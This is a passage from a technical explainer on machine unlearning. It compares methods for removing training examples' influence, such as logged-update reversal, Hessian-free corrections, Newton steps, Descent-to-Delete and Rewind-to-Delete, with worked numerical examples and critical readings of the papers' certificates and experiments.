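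Training the adapters one after another reduced accuracy only slightly before any deletions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 51.6% with S³T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on MMLU with S³T, but its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 46.3% to 43.0%. As with the other methods that start from a pretrained model, the developer would still have to retrain the base model to remove anything from the pretraining data.

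## Can the influence be subtracted using a record of training?

Rerunning training from a clean checkpoint gives an exact result, but the developer usually has to repeat most of the run. Using the training record to calculate how far the deleted example moved the weights, and then moving them back, would take less compute. But later training steps change that shift, so the amount to remove at the end differs from the amount the example originally added.

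### Adding back the logged updates

The simplest version is amnesiac unlearning, which Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh proposed in 2020. As Thudi and colleagues describe it, the program logs every update during training. To delete an example, it reverses all the updates that involved the example and leaves the rest unchanged.

Subtracting a logged update also removes the contributions of the retained examples in the same minibatch. It leaves the later updates in place, even though the program computed their gradients at weights that the deleted example had already shifted.

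The one-weight model from the re-execution example shows both problems. Its examples have targets A = 1, B = 5, C = 2 and D = 4. It trains on A and B together, then on C and D, with a learning rate of 0.1. In the first update, A moves the weight by 0.1 and B moves it by 0.5. Now delete B:

| What the program removes | Calculation | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.08 |
| The whole first update | 1.08 − 0.6 | 0.48 |
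| B's own part of the update | 1.08 − 0.5 | 0.58 |
| B's part, adjusted for the second step | 1.08 − 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.68 |

The counterfactual run, with B's slot left empty, ends at 0.68. Subtracting the full 0.5 that B added overshoots this value, because C and D raised the weight less after B had already raised it. Their combined curvature is 2, so the second step multiplied the gap between the two runs by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, leaving only 0.4 to remove.

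### Following the gap through later steps

The same calculation works approximately for a neural network. Let Δw be the correction, meaning the counterfactual weights minus the actual ones. (The worked example with momentum measured the gap the other way round.) At a step whose minibatch doesn't contain the deleted example, plain SGD changes the correction to

Δw ← (I − ηH)Δw

where H is the Hessian of that minibatch's average loss. If the minibatch does contain the example, the counterfactual run also misses the example's share of the update:

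Δw ← (I − ηH)Δw + (η/b)g

Here b is the minibatch size and g is the example's gradient at the actual run's weights. Researchers call it unrolling when they write out all the steps at once. For an example that the program used at step s of a run with T steps, the correction is

Δw ≈ (I − ηH_T)(I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{s+1}) (η/b)g_s

with one such term for every use. Removing only the example's logged contribution amounts to replacing every bracket with I, which is right only if the loss has no curvature. The product itself is still an approximation, because it assumes that gradients change in a straight line between the two runs. In the one-weight model they do, so the answer for B was exact.

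### One gradient, and a proxy for the error

Thudi and colleagues unrolled SGD by expanding every gradient around the initial weights, w₀. The final weights then equal w₀ plus two sums. The first contains the gradient each example would have had at w₀. The second contains the Hessian terms, and only this second sum depends on the order of training.

Their method, single-gradient unlearning, removes the deleted example from the first sum only:

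w ← w + (ηE/b)g(w₀)

where E is the number of passes over the data. It needs one gradient and no log. To remove the example from the second sum as well, the program would have to multiply a Hessian by a vector about once per training step. With minibatches of one example, that takes at least as much compute as training.

To measure how far the result is from the target, Thudi and colleagues use the verification error, which is the straight-line distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones. But anyone who can calculate it already has the retrained model. They therefore propose a proxy, the "unlearning error":

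e = ½η²σ(t − 1)‖w_t − w₀‖

Here t is the number of steps, σ is the average over training of the Hessian's largest singular value (a measure of the sharpest curvature), and the last factor is the distance the weights travelled. (One η seems to be a slip, since in SGD the gradients add up to the distance travelled divided by η. It doesn't affect correlations at a fixed learning rate.)

The proxy and the verification error rose together while an image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of 0.934 when training started from scratch and 0.967 when it started after 80 passes. These figures are weak evidence because any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate strongly. The correlations across 160 training set-ups are better evidence, at 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for CIFAR-100.

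The proxy is useful for comparing ways of training, but not for certifying a deletion. Its value is the same whichever example is deleted, and it is on a different scale from the verification error it stands in for. In one text classifier, the proxy was 85 and the verification error was 4.35. The experiments also only tested deleting the first minibatch of a stretch of training. The formula printed for them takes the gradient at the final weights, not at w₀, which would make the method a single step of gradient ascent.

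The proxy suggests that keeping the weights from moving far during training would make later deletions easier. Thudi and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the standard deviation of the model's raw scores for the possible labels. If the scores have to stay close together, the weights don't need to move as much. On the text classifier, which was trained on film reviews, the penalty cut the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 and barely changed accuracy, from 92.13% to 92.09%. Image classifiers lost more accuracy. A ResNet-18 network lost about four points for a 26% reduction in the proxy, and at the strongest setting its accuracy fell from 77% to 35%.

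None of this accounts for momentum or Adam. Thudi and colleagues trained without either, and without learning-rate schedules or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The code they started from reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with these features, compared with roughly 77% in their experiments.

Distance in weights is also at most weakly related to the results of a more common test. Graves and colleagues had judged amnesiac unlearning by whether an attacker could tell that an example was in the training data. When Thudi and colleagues repeated the method in 27 training set-ups, the correlation between the attacker's confidence and the verification error was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

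### A stored correction for every example

DeltaGrad (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) was an early attempt to account for the later steps. It saves the weights and gradients from the original run. When a deletion request arrives, it has to step through the whole run again as if the deleted example had never been there, using curvature estimates to predict most of the new gradients from the saved ones. It covers gradient descent and SGD, without momentum.

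In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate the full product for every training example in advance and save the resulting correction vector. To delete an example, the program adds its vector to the weights, adds noise for the certificate, and erases the vector.

The Hessian of a model with d weights has d² entries, far too many to store for a large network. But the correction only needs the Hessian multiplied by a vector, and standard software can compute that product without building the full matrix, in about the time of a few gradient calculations. Qiao and colleagues therefore call the method Hessian-free. It also never inverts the Hessian, unlike earlier methods that need a convex loss and a fully trained model.

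Deletion is then fast. In one test the program deleted 200 of 1,000 handwritten digits, one request at a time. For logistic regression this took 7 milliseconds in total, about 93,000 times faster than retraining after each request, and accuracy was 0.25 points below the retrained model's. For a small convolutional network with 21,840 weights it took 27 milliseconds, and accuracy was 2.25 points lower. But the network's certificate had ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, values so large that it guarantees practically nothing.

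The speed-up excludes the time spent calculating the vectors, which was 220 seconds for the logistic regression and 534 for the network. Retraining either model once took about 3.4 seconds, so the method saves time only after about 65 separate requests for the first model and 155 for the second. If all 200 requests had arrived together, retraining once would have been far quicker.

Preparation becomes a serious obstacle for larger models, because computation grows with the square of the number of examples. On a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each correction took 185 seconds to calculate and 43 megabytes to store. At that rate, preparing for the deletion of any image would take 107 days and about 2.2 terabytes, while retraining took under eight minutes. Qiao and colleagues suggest keeping one vector per user instead of one per example, which helps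 if a few users supplied most of the data.

The certificate covers only the published weights, but the saved vectors also contain information about the training examples. Each vector contains information about its own example, so Qiao and colleagues suggest that users could keep their own vectors and submit them with a deletion request. That wouldn't remove all of the deleted example's influence from the stored vectors, because the program calculated everyone else's vectors along a training path that the example had influenced, and erasing one vector doesn't change the others.

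### Why the corrections don't quite add up

According to a theorem in the same paper, the correction for several examples is the sum of their separate corrections, so the program can handle requests in any order. The theorem applies to the approximate corrections, but the examples' true effects can interact, even in the one-weight model.

Suppose someone deletes both B and C. B's saved correction is −0.4 and C's is −0.14, and applying both gives a weight of 0.54. The counterfactual run, training on A and then D, ends at 0.49. B's correction was wrong because it was calculated with C in the second step. Without C, the curvature of that step is 1 instead of 2, so 0.45 of B's 0.5 would have remained.

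The errors stayed fairly small in the tests on handwritten digits. After deleting 30% of the data, the distance to the retrained weights was 0.21 for logistic regression and 0.90 for the small network. For two earlier methods that use the Hessian, the distance for logistic regression was 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.06 after deleting 50 of 50,000 images, but those images may not have moved the weights much to begin with, and the comparison doesn't include the distance before unlearning.

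### When the product blows up

The error bound for deleting m examples is proportional to

ηGmρᵀ

where T is the number of training steps, G is the largest gradient the run encountered and ρ is the largest factor by which any bracket (I − ηH) can stretch a vector. If ρ is below 1, every step is a contraction and errors die away. For strongly convex losses, Qiao and colleagues conclude that the error shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows.

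This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the proof also requires the learning rate to shrink by a constant factor at every step. Small steps contract very little, so ρ, which must bound the contraction factor at every step, gets close to 1. Suppose the learning rate starts at 0.05 and falls by 0.5% a step, and the smallest curvature is 0.5. If ρ could stay at its initial value of 0.975, ρᵀ would be about 10⁻¹¹ after 1,000 steps. But the contraction factor rises to 0.9998 by the last step, so ρᵀ is at least 0.85.

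For neural networks the bound is usually worse. Downward curvature makes ρ greater than 1, so ρᵀ can grow exponentially. The theorem formally allows non-convex losses, but Qiao and colleagues say they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all its conditions.

Very sharp upward curvature causes trouble too. When ηh is more than 2, the factor 1 − ηh is below −1, and the calculated correction flips sign and grows at every step. The tests show how abruptly this happens. These are the distances to the retrained weights after deleting 1% of the data:

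| Learning rate | Logistic regression | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.437 |
| 0.3 | 5.581 | 122.2 |

At a learning rate of 0.3, the correction makes the model unusable. Unstable training on a small set of face photographs also lowered accuracy at a learning rate of only 0.004, to 71.9% after unlearning, compared with 80.9% for the retrained model.

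### Adding momentum to the product

Qiao and colleagues' derivation is for plain SGD. With momentum, the correction has to include the momentum total, m, as well as the weights. The equations from the earlier worked example carry over, with H in place of the single curvature h. A later step without the deleted example changes the pair of corrections to

Δw ← (I − ηH)Δw − ηβΔm

Δm ← HΔw + βΔm

where both right-hand sides use the values from before the step. As a single matrix acting on the joint state, this is

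J = [ I − ηH, −ηβI ; H, βI ]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. A use of the example at step s starts the pair at Δw = (η/b)g_s and Δm = −(1/b)g_s. The final correction is then

(Δw, Δm) ≈ J_T J_{T−1} … J_{s+1} (ηg_s/b, −g_s/b)

This adds little computation, since each step still needs only one Hessian-vector product, HΔw. It adds more to memory use, because the program has to keep two vectors per example throughout the calculation. A developer can discard Δm at the end unless they might resume training, in which case they have to store both vectors. For the CIFAR-10 network, that would double the 2.2 terabytes.

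### Adding Adam

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, works out the equivalent product for AdamW, in which the joint state is the weights and both averages. Write h = HΔw for the change in the minibatch's gradient. Then

Δm ← β₁Δm + (1 − β₁)h

Δv ← β₂Δv + 2(1 − β₂)gh

Δw ← (1 − ηλ)Δw − η[Δm̂/(√v̂ + ε) − m̂Δv̂/(2√v̂(√v̂ + ε)²)]

All products and divisions are entry by entry, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the hats again mark the correction for starting at zero. The term with Δv̂, which is absent for momentum, accounts for the change in the length of later steps. To apply this to a deleted example, the program would also subtract the example's share of the gradient from h at every step that used the example.

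Such a method would need to store three vectors per example, or about 6.5 terabytes for the CIFAR-10 network. It would also need the original run's m, v and step count at every step, so it would have to either log them or calculate the corrections during training.

Adam is harder to approximate linearly because v is an average of squared gradients. In the earlier case, a weight's gradient is a steady 1 until the deleted example raises it to 10 in one minibatch. This raises v from 1 to 1.099, so the right correction is −0.099, but the formula gives −0.18 and leaves v at 0.919. If a weight only ever received gradients from the deleted example, as might happen with the weights for a very rare word, the formula subtracts twice the true value. This makes v negative, so Adam can't take its square root. Sweeney's theorem excludes weights whose v̂ can reach zero.

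### Why rescaling an old update isn't enough

Sweeney's main concern is a language model trained in three phases. It learns general skills, then some private facts, and then safety training teaches it to refuse questions about the projects those facts concern. Later, someone wants the private facts removed. To a first approximation, the safety phase has turned the second phase's update, u, into Ju, where J is the whole AdamW product for the safety phase. Subtracting u, the obvious edit, therefore doesn't generally remove what the second phase contributed to the final model.

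Since J is a matrix, it can turn u as well as stretch it. Sweeney proves that if J turns u, no multiple of u gives an accurate correction. The part of Ju at right angles to u always remains, apart from a term proportional to the square of u's length.

To estimate Ju, Sweeney runs the safety phase again, starting from the pre-facts weights minus u, and takes half the difference between the shipped model and the resulting model. The edit then subtracts u and the estimated turn, with separately tuned coefficients. In all 60 trials, on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, this edit preserved refusals better than subtracting multiples of u. On a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is the counterfactual one, the average improvement was between 0.33 and 0.44.

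This supports the theory, but it's an odd way to unlearn anything. Running the safety phase from the pre-facts weights would take the same compute and produce the counterfactual model exactly. Sweeney edits the shipped model to preserve features of its particular training run, which seems a weak reason when the aim is to match a different run. The safety phase in the theorem also starts with Adam's averages, m and v, at zero. If a developer carried them over from the private-facts phase, the starting corrections for m and v would have to be included as well.

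### Estimating the effect from an older checkpoint

The developers of large language models rarely have a correction vector for each document, but they often have old checkpoints. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, use these in a method called Model State Arithmetic (MSA). It takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the deleted data, with weights w_c, and trains it briefly on only those data to get w_f. The difference is an estimate of what the data do to a model. MSA subtracts a multiple of it from the final weights:

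w ← w − α(w_f − w_c)

If retained data are available, the developer also trains on a sample of them and adds a multiple of the resulting change. The sample is the same size as the deleted set, so the amount of computation depends on that size and not on the length of the original run.

Earlier "task vector" methods calculated the difference from the final model. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this gives a poorer estimate because the final model has already learned the deleted data, much as gradient ascent gets a weak signal from an example the model fits perfectly. They found the older checkpoint worked better. Checkpoints closer to the deleted data gave the best results, but even ones from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier were useful. Rerunning training from such a checkpoint would take an enormous amount of compute.

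They tested MSA on three benchmarks. TOFU requires removing 1%, 5% or 10% of its invented authors. RESTOR first trains a model on false statements about well-known people and things, then checks whether unlearning restores the model's earlier knowledge. MUSE-Books includes attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. MSA was competitive with existing methods, including NPO, and often did better.

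For TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues also changed the scoring. One question asks which genre an invented author is best known for. The genre in the training data was French literature. A model trained without the author answered magical realism, and so did the model after MSA, as it should if unlearning worked. But nearly all the other words in the answer matched the deleted sentence, so a standard measure of word overlap gave it 0.87 out of 1, which counted as a failure to forget. The new scores use GPT-4o to classify each answer as closest in meaning to the deleted fact, to the answer of a model trained without that fact, or to some other wrong answer.

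These are better tests of whether the model behaves like a retrained one, but MSA has no certificate bounding the distance between its weights and the counterfactual ones. It uses a single number, α, in place of the entire product of later training steps. A single number generally can't replace that product, as Sweeney's theorem shows for a stored update. MSA also doesn't model momentum or Adam, and its formula leaves the saved optimiser state unchanged.

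## How do certificates bound the remaining influence and hide it with noise?

Subtracting an estimated correction leaves an error of unknown size. To certify the result, researchers prove a limit on how far the unlearned weights can be from the retrained ones, and the program then adds enough random noise to hide a difference of that size. The standard proofs cover optimisers that carry only the weights from one step to the next.

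### From a distance to an amount of noise

Researchers call the distance limit the sensitivity, written Δ. The usual way to hide it, the Gaussian mechanism, adds an independent, normally distributed random number to every weight. For ε up to 1, a large enough standard deviation is

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With Δ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 0.048. The noise in any one direction is therefore about five times as large as the gap, which makes the gap hard to detect.

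The proof limits the length of the gap but not its direction, so every weight needs noise. The length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a billion weights it is about 1,500, which is 150,000 times the gap it has to hide. Noise that large could easily ruin a model, so most of the research is on making Δ smaller.

Another option is to vary the amount of noise by direction. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) add less noise in directions where the retained data vary a lot, because a small change to the weights there changes predictions a lot. If one input to a linear model is typically a hundred times larger than another, and the two are uncorrelated, the larger input's weight gets a hundredth as much noise. The proof then has to measure the gap with each direction scaled to match its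 noise.

### Removal with a Newton step

A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, which a fully trained model reaches regardless of the order of its training examples. Unlearning therefore only requires finding where that minimum moves when an example is removed.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, estimate this with one Newton step:

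w ← w + H⁻¹g

Here g is the deleted example's gradient at the trained weights, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the retained data. The formula resembles gradient ascent with H⁻¹ in place of the learning rate, but the curvature of that loss determines the length of the step, so we don't have to guess when to stop.

The four examples have targets 1, 5, 2 and 4, and each has a loss of ½(w − target)². Full training sets w to the average target, 3. To delete the example with target 5, the program computes that example's gradient at w = 3, which is 3 − 5 = −2, and divides it by the total curvature of the other three examples, which is 3. Adding the result, −⅔, to the old weight gives 7/3 ≈ 2.33, which is exactly the average of 1, 2 and 4.

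The step is exact here because the curvature is constant. In logistic regression the curvature changes with the weights, so a small gap remains between the unlearned and retrained weights. At the retrained weights, the gradient of the loss on the retained data is zero. Anyone who has those data can compute the gradient at the unlearned weights, and a nonzero value is a trace of the deleted example. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss before training, which shifts the gradient by an amount the observer doesn't know. Sekhari and colleagues take the Newton step first and then add noise to the resulting weights.

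The main practical obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which would take up about 500 terabytes for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights.

### More than one step, more than one deletion

A Newton step is much more accurate when it starts close to the answer, so repeating it greatly reduces the error. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on logistic regression problems in which the number of examples grew with the number of weights. When the number of weights increased by a factor of 100, the error left after one step shrank by a factor of about 10, and the error left after two steps shrank by a factor of about 1,000.

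Deletion requests usually arrive over time, and each update inherits the previous one's error. According to Neel and colleagues, the error of Guo and colleagues' method grows in proportion to the number of deletions. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, work out how many Newton steps per deletion keep the error under control while a company deletes a fixed share of its data, one example at a time:

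| What the company keeps between deletions | Certificate for each published model separately | Certificate for the whole published series |
|---|---|---|
| The weights before noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only the published, noisy weights | 2 steps | 3 steps |

A certificate for the whole series requires more steps because the noise must hide the combined evidence from all the models. The extra steps shrink the gap, which keeps the noise tolerable. Starting from published weights requires another step because the old noise has to be removed first.

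In one test, Shang and colleagues deleted 300 of a logistic regression's 1,200 training examples, starting each update from the published weights and certifying the whole series. By the last deletion, the starting weights were on average 3,347 times as far from the retrained weights as the proof allowed. One Newton step reduced this to 139 times, and the finished update reduced it to 0.028 times.

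They also avoid storing the Hessian, because conjugate gradient finds the Newton step using only products of the Hessian with a vector. On data with very uneven curvature, ordinary gradient descent needed at least 125 times as much arithmetic to reach the same accuracy. In 14 of 3,000 deletions, the Newton steps were not accurate enough, and the program had to finish with gradient descent.

These are good results for a narrow class of models. The theorems assume a strongly convex loss, normally distributed inputs and fewer weights than examples. They also assume that people's deletion requests don't depend on the models they have seen.

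Doikov and Koloskova ask a related question about a single batch of deletions, which may be large enough to move the lowest point a long way. They prove that the distance it moves is at most

(γ/μ) × π

where γ is the deleted share of the data, μ measures how strongly convex the regulariser is (the penalty on large weights), and π is the length of the deleted data's gradient, including the regulariser's, at the retrained model. If the retrained model predicts the deleted examples well, π is usually small and there is little to undo. For example, with γ = 0.001, μ = 0.01 and π = 1, the distance is at most 0.1.

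For logistic regression, their Newton method needs a number of steps that grows with the square root of γπ/μ (with π now taken at the original model), plus a logarithmic term for the accuracy. They say this count doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, as the count for gradient descent does. That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of Newton's method, because the Newton analysis measures μ on a scale set by the data. With an ordinary penalty on squared weights, larger inputs make μ smaller and the step count larger. The paper has no experiments.

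### Continuing to train on the retained data

Descent-to-Delete, by Neel and colleagues, needs only gradients. After each deletion request, it takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps on the retained data and adds noise.

This works because deleting one example can't move the lowest point very far. If no example's gradient is longer than G and the loss has curvature of at least μ everywhere, one deletion from n examples moves it by at most about 2G/(μn). Call this limit s. Suppose the steps taken after each deletion together multiply the distance to the lowest point by c. If the distance was e before the request, afterwards it is at most

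c(e + s)

The distance never exceeds sc/(1 − c), however many requests arrive, provided it started below that. With c = 0.01, this bound is about 1% of s. Old errors shrink faster than new ones arrive, so the thousandth deletion needs no more noise than the first.

Neel and colleagues could certify the whole saved state only for losses that are strongly convex and smooth (the gradient can't change too abruptly), with bounded gradients. Certifying the whole state also takes more steps. If each step shrinks the distance by 1%, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their theorem requires about 1,360 steps for the first deletion from a model with 1,000 weights, and about 2,100 for one with a billion.

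If a convex loss has no positive lower bound on its curvature, adding a penalty on large weights provides one. A stronger penalty reduces the noise needed, but it also moves the lowest point further from that of the original loss. Even then, the certificate covers only the published model.

### How many examples can a company delete?

Sekhari and colleagues' measure of accuracy after unlearning is the deletion capacity, the largest number of examples that a method can remove while the expected loss on new data stays within some margin, α, of the best possible. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, compare this capacity for strongly convex losses. The last column of the table applies their formulas to a million examples, 10,000 weights, α = 0.01 and ε = 1:

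| Method | Capacity, for n examples and d weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Train with differential privacy and ignore requests | n√(αε/d) | 1,000 |
| Newton step, then noise | n × min(α, √α(ε/d)^¼) | 10,000 |
| Gradient descent, then noise | n√α | 100,000 |

The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the example shows how the capacities scale, not how many records a real company could delete. Importantly, the formula in the last row does not include d. Sekhari and colleagues had left open whether any method could achieve this.

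For a given gap, the noise vector grows quickly with the number of weights, but Allouah and colleagues fix the total length of the noise first, according to how much loss is acceptable, and then run gradient descent until the gap is small enough for that noise to hide. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.01 required a noise vector of length 1,500 for a billion weights. To reduce the length to 0.1, the gap has to shrink by a factor of about 15,000. If every step shrinks it by 1%, this takes only about 960 more steps. When the loss is strongly convex, a modest amount of computation can therefore replace a very large amount of noise, but a real network with a billion weights doesn't have a strongly convex loss.

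All this assumes that the deleted examples resemble the rest. Allouah and colleagues prove that a single outlier can make unlearning slower than retraining. Suppose a model is the average of 1,000 numbers, of which 999 are close to zero and one is a million. The average is about 1,000, and deleting the outlier should bring it to about zero. Descent-to-Delete starts from 1,000, whereas a new training run could start from zero and finish almost at once. An attacker could exploit this slowdown by contributing bad data and then asking for its deletion.

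The remedy changes the original training. For each weight, the program discards the largest and smallest gradients in the dataset and averages the rest, so outliers can't pull the model far away. Unlearning time no longer depends on how strange the deleted examples are. In a test on 1,000 synthetic examples, unlearning took up to ten times longer after ordinary training than after this robust version. But the developer has to decide in advance how many outliers to allow for, and calculating a separate gradient for every example adds computation.

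### Why convexity decides the outcome

The methods so far depend on contraction. If each step multiplies the gap by 0.99, 460 steps shrink it about a hundredfold. If each step can multiply it by 1.01, 1,000 steps can expand it about 21,000-fold. A proof about neural networks has to allow for expansion because the networks' losses can curve downwards.

Rewind-to-Delete, from Mu and Klabjan, trains with ordinary gradient descent for T steps and saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. After a deletion request, it loads that checkpoint, takes K steps on the retained data, and adds noise. The deleted example has already influenced the checkpoint, but that influence has had less time to grow than in the fully trained model.

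If nobody saved a checkpoint, the program can reconstruct one by working backward through training. With a small enough learning rate, the equation for a gradient-descent step has only one solution for the earlier weights, and the program can solve it for each step in turn. Unlike gradient ascent, this reverses each step.

When the deleted share is small, the noise is roughly proportional to

(1 + ηL)ᵀ − (1 + ηL)ᴷ

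where η is the learning rate and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. In a later paper, Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, prove similar bounds for convex and strongly convex losses. The table applies them to a run of 1,000 steps. It assumes that a step can multiply the gap by up to 1.01 for a general loss, 1 for a convex one and 0.99 for a strongly convex one. Each entry is the noise needed, as a share of what the bound requires with no re-running at all.

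| Steps re-run | General loss | Convex loss | Strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 900 | 63% | 10% | 0.007% |
| 990 | 9.5% | 1% | under 0.001% |

Re-running half of the training removes almost all the noise for a strongly convex loss, but less than 1% of it for a general loss. Reducing the noise a hundredfold for a general loss would mean re-running 999 of the 1,000 steps. The theorem covers neural networks, as Mu and Klabjan say, and rewinding always takes fewer steps than retraining. But with an expansion factor this large, a developer who wants a usable model has to repeat nearly the whole run.

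The worst case may be far from typical. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between disturbed copies of a network did not grow exponentially. But a certificate can't rely on that finding, because the certificate has to hold for every dataset and deletion the theorem allows.

Mu and Klabjan's main comparison in the original paper doesn't use the noise from the bound. It gives every certified method the same noise, with σ = 0.01. One test trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, then removed about 2% of the data by deleting some of the celebrities. The scores are AUCs, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

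| Model | Deleted celebrities | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Retrained | 0.946 | 0.984 |
| Rewound by 74% of training, with noise | 0.900 | 0.953 |

The target score on the deleted data is the retrained model's 0.946, and the rewound model fell well below it. Mu and Klabjan count a larger fall as better unlearning, but the rewound model also got worse on new photographs, so at least some of the fall is probably general damage from the noise.

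### Random minibatches

The original versions of Descent-to-Delete and Rewind-to-Delete use the whole dataset at every step, which is impractical for large models. *Descend or Rewind?* extends both to SGD.

Random minibatches complicate the proof because two runs on identical data can end up far apart by chance. But a certificate compares the distributions of possible results, so the proof can pair the two runs' random choices in any way that leaves each run's own distribution unchanged. This pairing is called a coupling. Mu and Klabjan use the same minibatches in both runs, but replace each deleted example with a random retained one in the counterfactual run.

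If m of the n examples are to be deleted, then on average a fraction m/n of the draws differ. Each difference changes that draw's gradient by at most 2G, so each step adds at most 2ηGm/n to the expected gap, on top of any contraction or expansion of the existing gap. Suppose η = 0.01, G = 1, and one example in a thousand is deleted. Each step then adds at most 0.00002. After 1,000 steps, the expected gap is at most 0.002 if each step multiplies the existing gap by 0.99, 0.02 if the factor is 1, and 42 if it is 1.01.

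After the checkpoint, the retraining and unlearning runs both use only retained data, so the proof can use the same minibatches for both. Later steps can then shrink or widen the gap that existed at the checkpoint, but they introduce no new differences.

The proof requires smooth losses and some control over the size of the gradients. One version gets this control by projection, moving the weights back into a fixed ball whenever they leave it. Another limits how noisy the minibatch gradients can be and how large the loss can be at the start. Both versions assume that the program draws examples with replacement, so the same example can come up twice in a row. Most training programs instead shuffle the data and use each example once per pass, a case Mu and Klabjan leave to future work.

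Bounding only the average gap also requires much more noise, because a few runs could have gaps far larger than the average. The proof uses Markov's inequality to show that the gap exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The noise has to hide this larger gap, so σ is multiplied by 1/δ, which is 100,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

For Descent-to-Delete on strongly convex losses, Mu and Klabjan can bound the average squared gap, which reduces the factor to 1/√δ, or about 316. With a typical gap of 0.01 and ε = 1, σ rises from 0.048 to about 15 for Descent-to-Delete and to about 4,800 for Rewind-to-Delete. The guarantee's δ also doubles. SGD further limits Descent-to-Delete because random minibatches keep the weights moving around the lowest point of the loss. Part of the bound therefore remains however many steps the program takes, and only a smaller learning rate reduces it.

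The general bound is far from practical use, even with the paper's own settings. One experiment trained a network with 136,386 weights on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would stay longer than a week. With the listed settings and 35% of training re-run, the theorem limits the expected gap to about 18. But the program kept the weights inside a ball of radius 10, so no two models could have been more than 20 apart. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires noise with a σ of nearly nine million per weight. Using the guaranteed limit of 20 instead would reduce σ to about 97, which is still far too much noise for such a model to be useful.

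Rewinding looks more promising in the experiments without noise. On the hospital records, it moved the weights towards those of the retrained network. Descent-to-Delete moved them away from those of both the original and the retrained networks, and the model's predictions improved on all the data, including the deleted records. On the celebrity photographs, Descent-to-Delete hardly changed the model, apparently because training had already brought the gradient close to zero. Rewinding lowered the score on the deleted photographs, but the distance to the retrained weights stayed about the same.

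Fine-tuning, a standard baseline in unlearning research, is Descent-to-Delete with SGD and no noise, so this is relevant to many other papers. Fine-tuning has no proven guarantee for neural networks, and in these two tests it didn't bring the weights closer to the retrained ones.

### Adding noise at every step

A program can add a little noise at each step instead of adding it all at the end. Langevin unlearning, which Chien and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains with noisy gradient descent, keeps the weights inside a fixed region, and continues in the same way on the retained data after a deletion. The noise randomly shifts the weights, so the distributions of two runs that started from different weights come to overlap. A second paper by the same group extends the idea to minibatches for convex losses, where the distribution of the weights converges to the same limit from any starting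 point.

The original version also has a theorem for non-convex losses, but its bound depends exponentially on several settings, including the size of the region. Chien and colleagues say the bound is "not tight enough to be applied in practice", and Mu and Klabjan left the method out of their experiments for this reason.

Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the shape of the loss by changing the unlearning steps. They clip each gradient, shortening any that is longer than a set limit. One step can then push two runs apart by at most a known amount, however sharply the loss curves. A regulariser pulls the weights of both runs towards zero, which brings them closer together, and fresh noise at every step hides part of the remaining difference. The proof adds up the effect of the noise over all the steps.

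Once the total is enough for the chosen ε and δ, the program can stop adding noise and train normally on the retained data to recover accuracy. This training doesn't weaken the certificate, but Dolgova and Stich found that it may not restore the lost accuracy.

The certificate also uses the weaker definition, and Mu and Klabjan think this kind of proof probably can't be extended to a comparison with an ordinary retrained model. The advantage is that the original training needs no special preparation, whereas Langevin unlearning adds noise during training as well as unlearning.

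Mu and Klabjan compared the clipped-noise method with Rewind-to-Delete on the hospital records, giving both the same number of unlearning steps:

| Model | AUC on deleted records | AUC on test records |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.753 | 0.740 |
| Retrained, without noise | 0.752 | 0.732 |
| Rewind-to-Delete, 35% of training | 0.726 | 0.723 |
| Clipped noise, same number of steps | 0.753 | 0.739 |

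The clipped-noise model made better predictions, and its score on the deleted records was closer to the retrained model's. But the original model's score was just as close, so this test can hardly detect whether any unlearning took place. The certificates guarantee practically nothing either, because Mu and Klabjan set ε to ten million and δ to 0.2.

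## Do certificates cover momentum, Adam and other optimisers with memory?

The proofs behind the last section's certificates cover gradient descent and SGD, which carry only the weights from one step to the next. Developers train most networks with momentum or Adam, which also carry running statistics of past gradients. To certify those optimisers in the same way, a proof would have to track these statistics too, and bound how far two runs can drift apart for every dataset and every deleted example.

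### How stable is momentum?

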